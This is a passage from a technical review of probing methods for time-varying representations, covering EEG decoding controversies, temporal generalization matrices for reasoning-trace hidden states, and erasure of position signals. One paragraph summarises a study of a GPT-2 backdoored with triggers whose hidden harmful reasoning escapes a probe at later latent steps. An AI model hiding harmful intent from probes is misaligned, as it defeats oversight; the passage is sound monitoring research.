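The last two rows use unfiltered data from the same person, with the classifier trained on one run and tested on another, so it could not succeed by recognising a neighbouring trial. It beat chance when the order was the same in both runs, but not when the order changed. The classifier had therefore learned something about the time since the start of the recording, which predicted the class only if the order stayed the same.

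Several of the original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that they had used unfiltered data and that drift had inflated their result. After filtering, their best network still reached 48.8% accuracy using only fast activity between 55 and 95 Hz. They also tested their classifiers on the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relied on drift should have assigned a blank screen to the class before or after it. Their classifiers did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, where chance was 5%.

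Palazzo and colleagues attributed the critics' much larger effect to longer sessions, which ran for over 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about four minutes in the original study. They argued that bored participants stop responding to the images, leaving only drift to classify. When they ran their own experiment in random order and gave each block an arbitrary label, accuracy was at most 11.4% in their main analysis.

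These results support a smaller role for drift in the original data than in the critics' data, but they don't show that the 48.8% came from the images. A blank screen changes brain activity, so a classifier trained on recordings of people viewing images may fail on blank-screen recordings even if it relies on drift. With a different filter, accuracy on the arbitrary block labels was up to 15.8% in pooled data and 19.6% when each person had a separate classifier. Palazzo and colleagues also found only chance accuracy when images were shown in random order and labeled correctly. They attributed this to the rapid mixing of classes, which they think suppresses the brain's response.

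In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, a follow-up from the critics' laboratory, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues addressed part of this objection by showing one man 40,000 images in random order, each for two seconds with a one-second pause. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy over 40 classes. The network that had reached 48.8% in the reply scored 2.5%, which is chance, though Ahmed and colleagues did not restrict it to fast activity. So EEG contains some information about an object's class, but these methods can extract very little of it from a single trial. They conclude that "the EEG signal encodes a clock" and that a classifier can read this clock in any design where class correlates with time.

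The remedy is to randomise the order before recording. Filtering afterwards is not enough, because one of the critics' classifiers still identified arbitrary blocks in filtered data well above chance.

A language model's hidden states depend only on the text in its context, so they do not drift from one run to the next. Within a trace, though, neighbouring states are correlated, and position takes the place of recording time. Testing a probe on held-out traces is like testing it on a second recording with the classes in the same order, because the probe can still rely on position.

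### Probe weights are not patterns

A sensor can have a significant weight in a probe without containing any decodable information of its own, as Penny, Sambrook and Renoult (2026) explain in *Testing for interactions in multivariate data*. Researchers often use large weights to identify where a signal comes from, which Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 is a mistake.

A probe can give a large weight to an input that contains no information about the signal. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, $x_1=s+n$, and a second measures only the same noise, $x_2=n$. The best probe for $s$ is $w=(1,-1)$, because $x_1-x_2=s$. The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's because subtracting its reading cancels the noise.

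Haufe's correction converts the weights into a pattern, which describes how each sensor changes with the variable. King and Wyart write it as

$$P=\Sigma_X\,w\,\Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance of the measurements and $\Sigma_{\hat y}$ the covariance of the probe's outputs. If $s$ has variance 1 and is independent of the noise, then $P=(1,0)$, which correctly assigns the signal to the first sensor alone.

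The distinction also affects the matrix. Suppose that at a later time the noise reaches only the second sensor, so $x_1=s$ and $x_2=n$. The pattern is still $(1,0)$, but the best probe is now also $(1,0)$. If $s$ is $\pm1$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, each probe gets a perfect AUROC of 1 at its own time and 0.68 at the other. The matrix looks like evidence that the code changed, but only the noise did. A drop away from the diagonal shows that a probe works less well at another time, and comparing the patterns can show whether the content moved.

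This error also applies to language models, because the dimensions of a hidden state are correlated and position is one source of that correlation. A content probe may give weight to a position direction to subtract position from its estimate, so overlap between the probe's weights and a known position direction does not by itself show that the probe relies on position to predict the label. The error also matters for steering, because moving a state along $w$ in the example would lower the second coordinate, which the real signal never does.

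### Thousands of cells

A matrix contains so many scores that some will look significant by chance. If none of the 1,296 cells in the MNE-Python example contained any information, about 65 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00004. A real effect could easily fail a test that strict. Penny and colleagues explain that the correction is too strict for brain data because it treats the tests as independent, whereas neighbouring points are highly correlated.

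Cluster tests use the correlation between adjacent cells. In a common version, the researcher computes a test statistic for each cell across participants, marks the cells that pass a preliminary threshold, groups adjacent marked cells into clusters, and adds up the statistics in each cluster. The researcher then subtracts chance from every participant's matrix, flips the signs of about half of the matrices, chosen at random, and records the largest cluster that results. After thousands of repetitions, a cluster in the real data counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of the recorded clusters. King and Wyart used cluster tests on their matrices, as did Sandhaeger and Siegel.

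A significant result for a cluster applies to the cluster as a whole and, as Penny and colleagues note, doesn't establish that any particular point inside it is significant. A cluster that starts at 150 milliseconds is therefore weak evidence that the code begins then, and the exact outline of a square or band deserves little weight.

The number of tests can be much larger with language models. Dividing traces into 100 intervals and repeating the analysis at 32 layers gives 320,000 cells, of which about 16,000 would pass at the 5% level by chance. Reporting only the best layer is also multiple testing, unless the researcher chooses that layer using separate data. There are usually no participants whose matrices could be flipped, because all the traces come from one model. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels between whole traces, retrain the probes and record the largest cluster each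 time. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would break the correlation between neighbours and greatly overstate the significance of ordinary clusters.

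## Applying the matrix to tokens of reasoning

To build a temporal generalization matrix from reasoning traces, a researcher has to choose which layer to use, which token represents a step, and what counts as the same time in two traces of different lengths, since the traces have no shared starting event like the stimulus in a brain experiment. The pattern in the matrix can depend as much on these choices as on how the model encodes information. Nobody appears to have published a full matrix for long written traces, although several studies have measured parts of one.

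### Choosing a time axis

Absolute position is the simplest axis. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) trained probes at nine fixed token counts to predict whether a trace would ever reach a conclusion. With 200 traces, the AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.62 at every count. Absolute position suits this question because someone monitoring a running model knows the token count but not the final length. It works less well for questions about intermediate values, which the model computes at different positions in different traces.

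Relative position, the fraction of a trace completed so far, puts traces of different lengths on the same scale. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much hidden states change from one token to the next, then used linear interpolation to put correct and incorrect traces on a common axis. Interpolation is reasonable for a measure of change, but interpolating a probe's inputs would blend the hidden states of two neighbouring tokens into a state the model never computed, so it is better to use the nearest real token. Relative position also distorts elapsed time, since the same fraction covers more tokens in a longer trace.

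Step number depends on how the model lays out its work. When Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B no formatting instructions, it wrote numbered "Step" sections in 64.5% of its GSM8K solutions, averaging 4.6 steps. Other solutions were single blocks of text, averaging 7.7 sentences. The fourth step is therefore near the end of a typical solution in the first format, while the fourth sentence is about halfway through one in the second.

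The remaining option is to count tokens from an event, such as the model computing an intermediate value. Neuroscientists do something similar with continuous speech. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) aligned brain recordings to the start of each phoneme, syllable or word, and built matrices covering 7.5 seconds before it to 5 seconds after. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a study of people producing language, also tested for the previous and next items at each moment. Testing for adjacent items would be useful for reasoning traces too, because a model may still represent one intermediate value while it computes the next.

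### One pair of traces on three axes

An invented example shows how much the axis matters. Suppose a model computes a yes-or-no value, such as whether an intermediate result is even. In half of its traces, which are 100 tokens long, it computes the value at token 20. In the other half, which are 200 tokens long, it computes the value at token 100. In both, the hidden state carries the value for the next 80 tokens.

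A stable code would use one direction for all 80 tokens, while a changing code would switch to a perpendicular direction after the first 40. With the same signal and noise as in the earlier examples, a well-aligned probe has an AUROC of 0.92 if every trace carries the value. The table compares two times on each axis. If a cell has two transfer scores, the first is for the probe trained at the earlier time and tested at the later one.

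| Time axis | Times compared | Stable code, same time | Stable code, transfer | Changing code, same time | Changing code, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens since the computation | 20 and 60 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Absolute position | 40 and 120 | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.74 |
| Relative position | 0.4 and 0.65 | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.84 | 0.74, 0.68 |

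Only the first axis clearly separates the two codes. Their scores are identical on the absolute axis because tokens 40 and 120 both happen to sample the first direction. At token 40, only the short traces carry the value. At token 120, the short traces have ended and the long ones are 20 tokens past their computation. Adding tokens 80 and 160 would reveal a misleading difference. With the changing code, the probe from token 40 would score 0.50 at token 80, 0.92 at token 120 and 0.50 again at token 160. These scores would suggest that an earlier code returns, which doesn't happen in any of the traces.

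On the relative axis, the changing code looks fairly stable. At 0.4, the short traces encode the value along the first direction, and the long traces don't encode it yet. By 0.65, the short traces encode it along the second direction and the long traces along the first. No trace uses the same direction at both points, but the probe trained at 0.4 scores 0.74 at both.

Counting from the computation works here because I assumed — in effect — that the code changes a fixed number of tokens after it.

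If the model instead switches codes when it begins a new step, or when it is about to use the value, then aligning traces by time since the computation blurs the change. A researcher who doesn't know which event matters can align the traces to each candidate and see which gives the clearest pattern. Because this means trying several analyses, the researcher should choose the event using half of the problems and report the result on the other half.

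Unequal trace lengths also change which traces each cell contains. On the absolute axis, everything after token 100 comes from the long traces, which may come from harder problems. Using a fixed window around the event and only traces that cover all of it keeps the same traces in every cell.

### Layers and tokens

A matrix should use the same layer throughout. Kudo and colleagues used a separate probe for every variable, token and layer, and looked for the first token at which the best layer's accuracy exceeded 90%. For the problem "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", probes on Qwen 2.5 7B reached this level for B at token 16 of the trace and for A at token 36. Taking the best layer works well for finding when a value first becomes decodable. But each probe was tested only at its own token, so these scores form the diagonal of a matrix. If the layer varied between tokens, the off-diagonal scores would be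 hard to interpret, because a failure to transfer could come from the change of layer.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* represents each step by the hidden state of its last token. Because of the causal mask, only this token can attend to the whole step. It is also often a full stop or a line break, so it varies little from step to step. Averaging the hidden states across the step reduces noise but blends any codes that change within it.

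Keeping the token similar matters because a hidden state also contains the identity of its own token. This is why Furuya and Tanimura left out the embedding layer, where a change from one position to the next reflects only a change of token. A probe trained where the model writes "5" can learn to recognise that token, and will then fail at the comma that follows. In the matrix, this failure would look like a changing code even if the model represented the value the same way at both tokens.

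In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied a case in which all the tokens are the same. They placed a row of dots between a question and its answer, so the model could compute while processing the dots but could not write any reasoning. With the dots, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, rose from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. They then applied the logit lens, which uses the model's output vectors to turn a hidden state from any layer into scores for possible tokens.

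When the question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was clearest in the first few dots and the second number in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. The dots are all the same token, so token identity can't explain this order, but they still differ in position. The logit lens uses the same vectors everywhere, so it resembles a single row of the matrix. It can miss values that the model represents in some other form.

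When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value became decodable just before the model wrote it. A probe that succeeds at that point may be detecting the next token, so its success is weak evidence that the model is holding the value in memory.

### When attention fetches a value again

A value missing from a transformer's current hidden state can still be available, because attention can copy it from an earlier token. A low score at time $t'$ therefore means only that the probe can't decode the value from that token's state at that layer.

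*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* contains a clear example. It studied a small model that reasons through six latent thoughts, which are hidden states that the model feeds back to itself as inputs instead of writing words. The task was to compute

$$s_2=x_1x_2+1,\qquad s_3=s_2x_3+1 \pmod{50}.$$

Probes could decode the intermediate value $s_2$ at all six thoughts. They could not decode the last input, $x_3$, at any of the thoughts, but assigned it a probability of about 0.85 at the answer token. Several attention heads at that token attended directly to $x_3$ in the prompt, so the model still had access to $x_3$ and retrieved it when it was needed.

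The same study shows how a filled square can make a value seem more important than it is. The researchers ran the model with a wrong $x_2$, then patched in single hidden states from a correct run. Patching the first thought restored the right answer in about 80% of cases and patching the second in about 70%, but patching later thoughts had no effect. This suggests that the model relies mainly on the early copies of $s_2$. The later copies may still be useful, because the earlier thoughts still held the wrong value when the later ones were patched. In a separate test, the researchers cut off the answer token's other routes to $s_2$ and found that access to any one of the first four thoughts was enough to recover most of the accuracy.

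Models also retrieve values from earlier in a written trace. Kudo and colleagues found that patching changed a result only at the equation being written, the latest equation containing the information needed, or the latest one stating the value. If a trace contains "B=5" and uses B again 300 tokens later, a matrix for B could therefore show successful decoding at both places and none in between. In a brain recording, this reactivated pattern might suggest an unusual kind of memory, but ordinary attention would produce it in a transformer.

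### What researchers have measured so far

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) report the only full matrix among the closest studies, in *Under the Hood*. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps everything it remembers in states of fixed size. The model cannot look back at earlier words, so re-reading is not a concern. They trained probes to detect whether the verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In every test sentence, the subject was at step 0, a noun with the opposite grammatical number was at step 3, and the verb was at step 6.

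In sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form, probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's data, but probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network used a short-lived code near the subject and a longer-lasting one afterwards. Token identity could explain part of this difference, since a word such as "dogs" is already marked as plural.

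In sentences that the network got wrong, accuracy fell below chance at steps 4 and 5. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the information was gone. But accuracy would also fall below chance if the network had switched to the grammatical number of the noun at step 3, because that noun always had the opposite number. The network may still have been encoding number in the same way, but with the wrong value.

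Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, offer a way to tell these apart. They used yes-or-no questions asked outside the conversations they wanted to study to find a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers. They then applied this direction as a probe after each turn of a conversation, which amounts to one row of a matrix. Their score is the probe's output for the true answer minus its output for the false one, so a shift common to both cancels out.

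During a conversation about a model's consciousness, the score became negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed positive for basic, unrelated questions. The direction therefore still separated true from false outside that topic. A researcher who finds below-chance scores in a reasoning trace could run the same check by testing the probe, at the same point in the trace, on facts that the trace gives no reason to revise.

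Two other studies tested transfer between token positions, with mixed results. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at a token added for a true-or-false judgement and tested them at the end of the text without that token. The probes transferred well in Gemma 2 2B, but were near chance in Llama 3.2 3B and not significantly better than chance in Qwen 2.5 3B, so a matrix from one model may not hold for another. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes for whether a program was correct lost some accuracy when the token position varied but still worked, and late tokens were the most informative.

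In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested transfer between conditions instead of between times. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a small, older model, to reason through latent thoughts and respond to two triggers. The first trigger led to harmful reasoning, and the second allowed that reasoning to affect the output. With only the first trigger, the output was still harmless about 92% of the time. At each of six thoughts, Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish cases with both triggers from cases with only the second, then tested at the same thought whether it could distinguish cases with only the first trigger from cases with neither.

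| Out of 1,000 cases each | First thought | Sixth thought |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning that the probe missed | 113 | 437 |
| Ordinary reasoning that the probe correctly passed | 906 | 917 |

The probe therefore missed more of the harmful reasoning, while false alarms stayed rare. (These counts give an accuracy of 74.0% at the sixth thought, but the paper elsewhere reports 58.3%.) Ramjee attributes this to the model planning harm early and then suppressing it. The hidden states with and without the first trigger do become more similar, which is consistent with a fading signal. But the direction that separates them may also have changed from the one the probe learned. Testing the first thought's probe on all the later thoughts, and training new probes on the test conditions, would help distinguish these explanations. The probe may also detect the trigger itself, which appears in every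 harmful case and in no ordinary one.

Another approach compares one shared probe with separate probes for each time. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, studied a model that starts with masked text and fills it in over 32 steps. The same masked position exists at every step, so positions don't need to be aligned across steps. At the final step, the shared probe identified a word's part of speech with 60.2% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for a probe trained on that step alone. For the exact token, the figures were 15.5% and 14.6%.

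These results suggest that the code changes little, but a shared probe could also work by combining different codes. In the invented example, a shared probe halfway between two perpendicular directions would score 0.84 at both times, even though neither separate probe would transfer to the other time. With 32 perpendicular directions, a shared probe's score would fall to 0.60. Lu's result is therefore evidence against a completely new code at every step, but not against a few distinct codes.

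Researchers can also compare the probes' directions without testing them on new data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained probes to tell whether a model had learned about a name early or late in its training. Across the last eight tokens of a question, the probes' directions had cosine similarities clearly different from zero, while probes trained on random labels had similarities near zero. This shows that the directions overlap, but not that a probe would transfer well. For example, a cosine of 0.3 would be very unlikely by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. In the invented example, a probe off by that angle would score 0.66 instead of 0.92.

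### A recipe for written traces

The following steps would produce a full matrix for an intermediate value in written reasoning.

1. Choose a value with two equally common outcomes that should not affect the length of the trace, such as whether an intermediate result is odd or even.
2. Write problems that lead the model to compute this value at many different token positions, and that require different amounts of work afterwards.
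3. In each trace, mark the token where the value first appears and every later place where the model repeats or uses it.
4. Set a window around the first appearance, for example from 20 tokens before it to 200 after, with a point every 10 tokens. This gives 23 probes and 529 scores. Keep only traces that cover the window without repeating the value, and report how many this removes.
5. Choose a layer using a separate set of problems, and use it for the whole matrix.
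6. Split the data by problem, train one probe at each time, and compute the AUROC separately at each test time. Apply the rescaling learned at the training time without refitting it.
7. Compare the scores with position-only baselines for absolute position, relative position and remaining length. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* also tests a fixed probe separately within five intervals of the trace.
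8. Repeat the analysis using only tokens that end a sentence. If a changing code now looks stable, differences in token identity probably caused the change.
9. Rebuild the matrix with time measured backwards from the next use of the value, including traces that use it again. A sharper pattern on this axis would suggest that the code changes as the model prepares to use the value.
10. Compare each low off-diagonal score with the two matching scores on the diagonal. For scores below 0.5, test the same probe on a value that should not have changed.
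11. If the value disappears and later returns, block attention from the later tokens to the earlier mentions and run the model again. If the value no longer returns, the model was re-reading it. If it still returns, the model may have kept it in the tokens between, in a form that the probes could not detect.

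## Subtracting or erasing the position signal

To test whether a probe relies on position, a researcher can remove the position signal from the hidden states, retrain the probe on what is left, and see whether it still works. The next section covers controls that leave the states unaltered. Unlike steering with a progress vector, which adds a direction to the hidden state to change what the model does, these methods remove directions to change what a probe can detect. Researchers can't observe the position part of a hidden state directly, so every method has to estimate it, and the estimate usually includes some content.

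### Averages over texts and positions

The simplest estimate is an average. If a researcher averages the hidden states at position 100 over thousands of texts, most differences between the texts cancel, leaving what states at position 100 have in common. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the state of text $c$ at position $t$ as

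$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

For $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the first three terms are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t}h_{c,t},\qquad \mathrm{pos}_t=\frac1C\sum_c h_{c,t}-\mu,\qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c=\frac1T\sum_t h_{c,t}-\mu .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the states, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average state at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average state of text $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is whatever remains. A two-way analysis of variance uses the same split.

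Song and Zhong found that the position terms change smoothly from token to token, often along a spiral, and occupy only about a dozen dimensions. The context terms cluster by topic. The table shows averages across layers, measured on web text. Relative size compares the position terms with the full states, each measured along the direction in which it is largest.

| Model | Relative size of position terms | Dimensions they occupy | Average cosine between position and context terms |
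|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, position and context are nearly perpendicular, so subtracting one barely affects the other. The separation is weaker in Llama 2, where the average cosine reached 0.32 on Wikipedia text. This may be because GPT-2, like BERT, adds a learned vector for each position to its inputs, while Llama 2 uses rotary encoding. Most current models also use rotary encoding. Their position terms are probably small too, but a probe can still detect a small signal if it is consistent.

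Subtracting $\mathrm{pos}_t$ from every state makes the average state the same at all positions. This affects probes pooled across positions, but it doesn't change the AUROC of a probe tested at a single position, because it shifts both classes equally. A temporal generalization matrix built from exact positions therefore stays the same.

The model uses the position signal that subtraction removes. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, removed position averages from the input to the attention layers of a running model with 1.1 billion parameters. Removing them for the first four tokens raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.06 to 12.28. Removing the content part of the same tokens raised it only to 6.63. Many attention heads give the first tokens high scores, and these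 scores fell sharply without the position averages. A researcher can safely subtract position averages from recorded states used only to train a probe. Subtracting them in a running model also disrupts attention, so worse performance would not show that the model needs to know how far along it is.

### When the averages miss the content

The decomposition can mislead when content changes over time. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state has these values in two contexts:

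| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Context B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The global mean is 4 and the position terms are −3 and +3. Both context terms are zero because A and B have the same average. A researcher who treated the context term as the content would conclude that the two contexts are identical, although they differ by 2 at both times. All the content is in the residual, which is +1 then −1 for A, and −1 then +1 for B.

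A probe trained at time 1 learns that a higher value means A, but at time 2 a higher value means B, so the probe ranks the two contexts in the wrong order whether or not the position terms are subtracted. If the terms stay in, both values at time 2 lie above the probe's cut-off of about 1, so it labels both contexts A and gets one right. If the terms are subtracted, the probe gets both wrong. A pooled probe on this coordinate would be at chance, since each context averages 4 across the two times.

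The residual here is an interaction, meaning that the effect of context depends on time. Running values in a reasoning trace can behave this way, because the model keeps updating them and their average over the trace may carry little information. The context term is better suited to facts that stay fixed, and subtracting it risks removing them. If A were 5 at both times and B were 3 at both times, subtracting each context's average would leave nothing to decode.

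### Demixed principal component analysis

Neuroscientists have a version of this decomposition that allows content to change over time. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which a recording varies most, whatever the cause. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, first split the recording $X$ into averages for each cause. For an experiment with a stimulus $s$ and a decision $d$, these are

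$$X=X_t+X_{ts}+X_{td}+X_{tsd}+X_{\text{noise}} .$$

The first term is the time course that all conditions share, and the next two are the effects of the stimulus and the decision. The stimulus term $X_{ts}$ combines the stimulus's average effect with its interaction with time, because Kobak and colleagues see little point in separating them when all neural activity changes with time. In the example above, the whole difference between A and B would go into this term.

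For each part $X_\phi$, the method then finds a decoder $D$, which compresses the full recording into a few numbers, and an encoder $F$, which turns those numbers back into activity. It chooses them to minimise

$$\lVert X_\phi-FDX\rVert^2=\lVert X_\phi-FDX_\phi\rVert^2+\lVert FD(X-X_\phi)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right penalises losing the wanted signal, and the second penalises picking up any other signal. A stimulus decoder therefore has to avoid directions in which the shared time course is strong.

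Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats. The shared time course made up 65% to 90% of the signal's variance, so most of the variance did not depend on the stimulus or the decision. In one task, monkeys remembered the frequency of a vibration for three seconds, and the code for it rotated during the delay. The method can also be useful when the content is itself a length of time. *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* uses it to separate activity related to the interval an animal has to reproduce from the time course common to all intervals.

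The method works with discrete variables and needs data for every combination of them. In one experiment, rats made almost no mistakes on pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those odours out. They also needed about 100 neurons for good results. A language model has far more dimensions than that, but missing combinations would be a serious problem. If the final answer never appears in the first tenth of a trace, there is no data on what the model's state would look like in that case.

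Unequal numbers of examples cause a different problem by introducing correlations between factors. In a simulation by Kobak and colleagues, the activity produced by two factors was uncorrelated when all four combinations of the factors had 10 data points, but the correlation rose to 0.8 when two of the combinations had 100. The researchers correct this by averaging within each combination first, then weighting all combinations equally.

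Even with balanced data, the method fails if the main directions for two variables coincide. Partial overlap is common, and researchers have to decide which variable to assign the shared part to. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* separates an animal's location from the current arrangement of goals by subtracting from the location components anything that lies along the goal component. The opposite order would have counted the overlap as location.

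### A time signal made of content

A component that tracks time may consist entirely of content. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, asked 1,100 people to type out the story of Cinderella and a typical daily routine. They divided each text into short sentence-like units and used a language model to turn each unit into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Using demixed principal component analysis, they found a time component that the two kinds of text shared.

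Nour and colleagues tested this component on 10,000 short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used it to classify passages as coming from the start or the end of a story, with 62.9% accuracy. A component specific to one kind of text reached 53.8%, which was not significantly better than chance.

The language model had processed each unit separately, without the surrounding text, so its vectors could not contain a count of earlier words. The shared component must come from the wording and meaning of the units. For example, stories often open by setting a scene. Hidden states from a reasoning trace probably contain both this kind of signal and a true position signal, and averaging over traces puts both into $\mathrm{pos}_t$. Subtracting $\mathrm{pos}_t$ would then remove some of the content that distinguishes restating a problem from stating an answer.

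### Predictable and new information

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, split each hidden state into a part that can be predicted from earlier states and a part that is new. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses a learned attention mechanism to predict as much of the state as possible. The new part is the remainder, which is perpendicular to the prediction, and the method describes it with a small number of active features. They developed the method as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks hidden states into features but treats each token as independent of the others.

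A token's hidden state is far from independent of the states before it. Lubana and colleagues found that the states of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would capture about an eighth of the variance of an unrelated vector. The states also became more complex as the text went on. In tests, the part of each state that was predictable from earlier ones separated stories into events and traced smooth paths through dialogues between a user and an assistant.

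This method separates old information from new, which is different from separating position from content. A position clock at token 101 is almost fully predictable from token 100, so most of it should end up in the predictable part. But an intermediate value that the model computed at token 40 and still represents would end up there too. A probe on the new part could help find when a result first appears. If the same probe failed 50 tokens later, the model might still represent the result.

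### Erasing every linear trace of position

Concept erasure aims to make a chosen variable undetectable to any linear probe. The erasure test described earlier removes one probe's direction, but a new probe can often find the variable along other directions. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves exactly when this becomes impossible. For a variable with several classes, such as early, middle and late tokens, these conditions are equivalent:

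- No linear predictor does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same average hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with the class labels.

Many transformations meet these conditions. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}P\,W\,(h-\mathbb{E}[h]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the variable after this rescaling, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the average state at each position also gives every position the same average, but requires knowing each new token's position. LEACE doesn't require this because it applies the same transformation to every state.

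The result depends on which position variable the researcher erases. If it is the token index $k$, LEACE removes a single direction. A coordinate that rises until the middle of a trace and then falls symmetrically has no linear correlation with $k$, so it remains and still distinguishes the middle from the ends. Dividing traces into ten bins and erasing the bin labels removes up to nine directions, which removes more of a curved position signal. Even then, a nonlinear probe may detect position, for example if the spread of the states changes along the trace.

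Researchers should test the erasure on new traces, because an unpenalized linear probe for position gets an AUROC of 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit LEACE. If LEACE is fit on too little data, some position information will remain in new traces. The number of traces probably matters more than the number of tokens, as it does when training a probe.

### Why erasure removes content too

When content and position are correlated, removing the position signal usually weakens the content signal too. Suppose half of the tokens are early and half are late, and 10% of the early tokens and 90% of the late ones are labeled as checking. One coordinate of the hidden state has a mean of +1 for checking tokens and −1 for the others, with noise of standard deviation 1. A second coordinate encodes exactly whether the token is early or late.

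The first coordinate averages −0.8 for early tokens and +0.8 for late ones, only because checking is more common later. Subtracting these averages removes the whole difference as if position caused it. Late checking tokens move from +1 to +0.2 and early non-checking tokens from −1 to −0.2, which shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.4. The pooled score falls sharply because these two groups account for 81% of all comparisons between a positive and a negative example.

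| What the researcher removes | AUROC, all tokens together | AUROC, early or late tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary position averages | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Position averages that weight both classes equally | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The original 0.98 is too high because the probe also uses position. The 0.67 is too low, and someone who saw only this score might conclude that the probe mostly detected position. LEACE gives the same 0.67 here. If the second coordinate were missing, the checking coordinate would be the only one that correlates with position, so LEACE would remove it and the score would fall to 0.50, even though the state would contain no separate position signal.

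The last row uses the weighting that Kobak and colleagues recommend. At each position, the researcher averages the positive and negative examples separately, then takes the midpoint of the two averages. This requires content labels only for the data used to estimate the averages, but both classes must occur at every position.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. An eraser that removes one of two associated variables from the data as a whole must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased variable detectable among examples with the same content. In the checking example, early checking tokens end up at 1.8 and late ones at 0.2, so position is still detectable among them.

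He and colleagues also predict the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two content classes in units of noise, and $\beta$ the difference in the label's frequency between the two position groups. For comparisons that follow the association, such as a late positive against an early negative, the AUROC becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

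With $\Delta=2$ and $\beta=0.8$, it falls from 0.92 to 0.61. The formula assumes normal noise and the same distance between classes in both groups.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to reduce the damage with an eraser called SPLICE, which keeps the covariance between the hidden states and the content unchanged. They also proved that a linear probe retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE, because the two erasers remove the same directions and an invertible linear map connects their outputs. SPLICE can still help when the probe has a weight penalty or when the model's later layers stay fixed.

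He and colleagues instead modify LEACE to remove only the directions that differ between early and late tokens within each content class. In the example, this would remove the second coordinate and leave the first intact, giving a pooled AUROC of 0.92. The method needs content and position labels only during fitting. A position probe on the resulting states would still score above chance, because checking itself predicts that a token is late.

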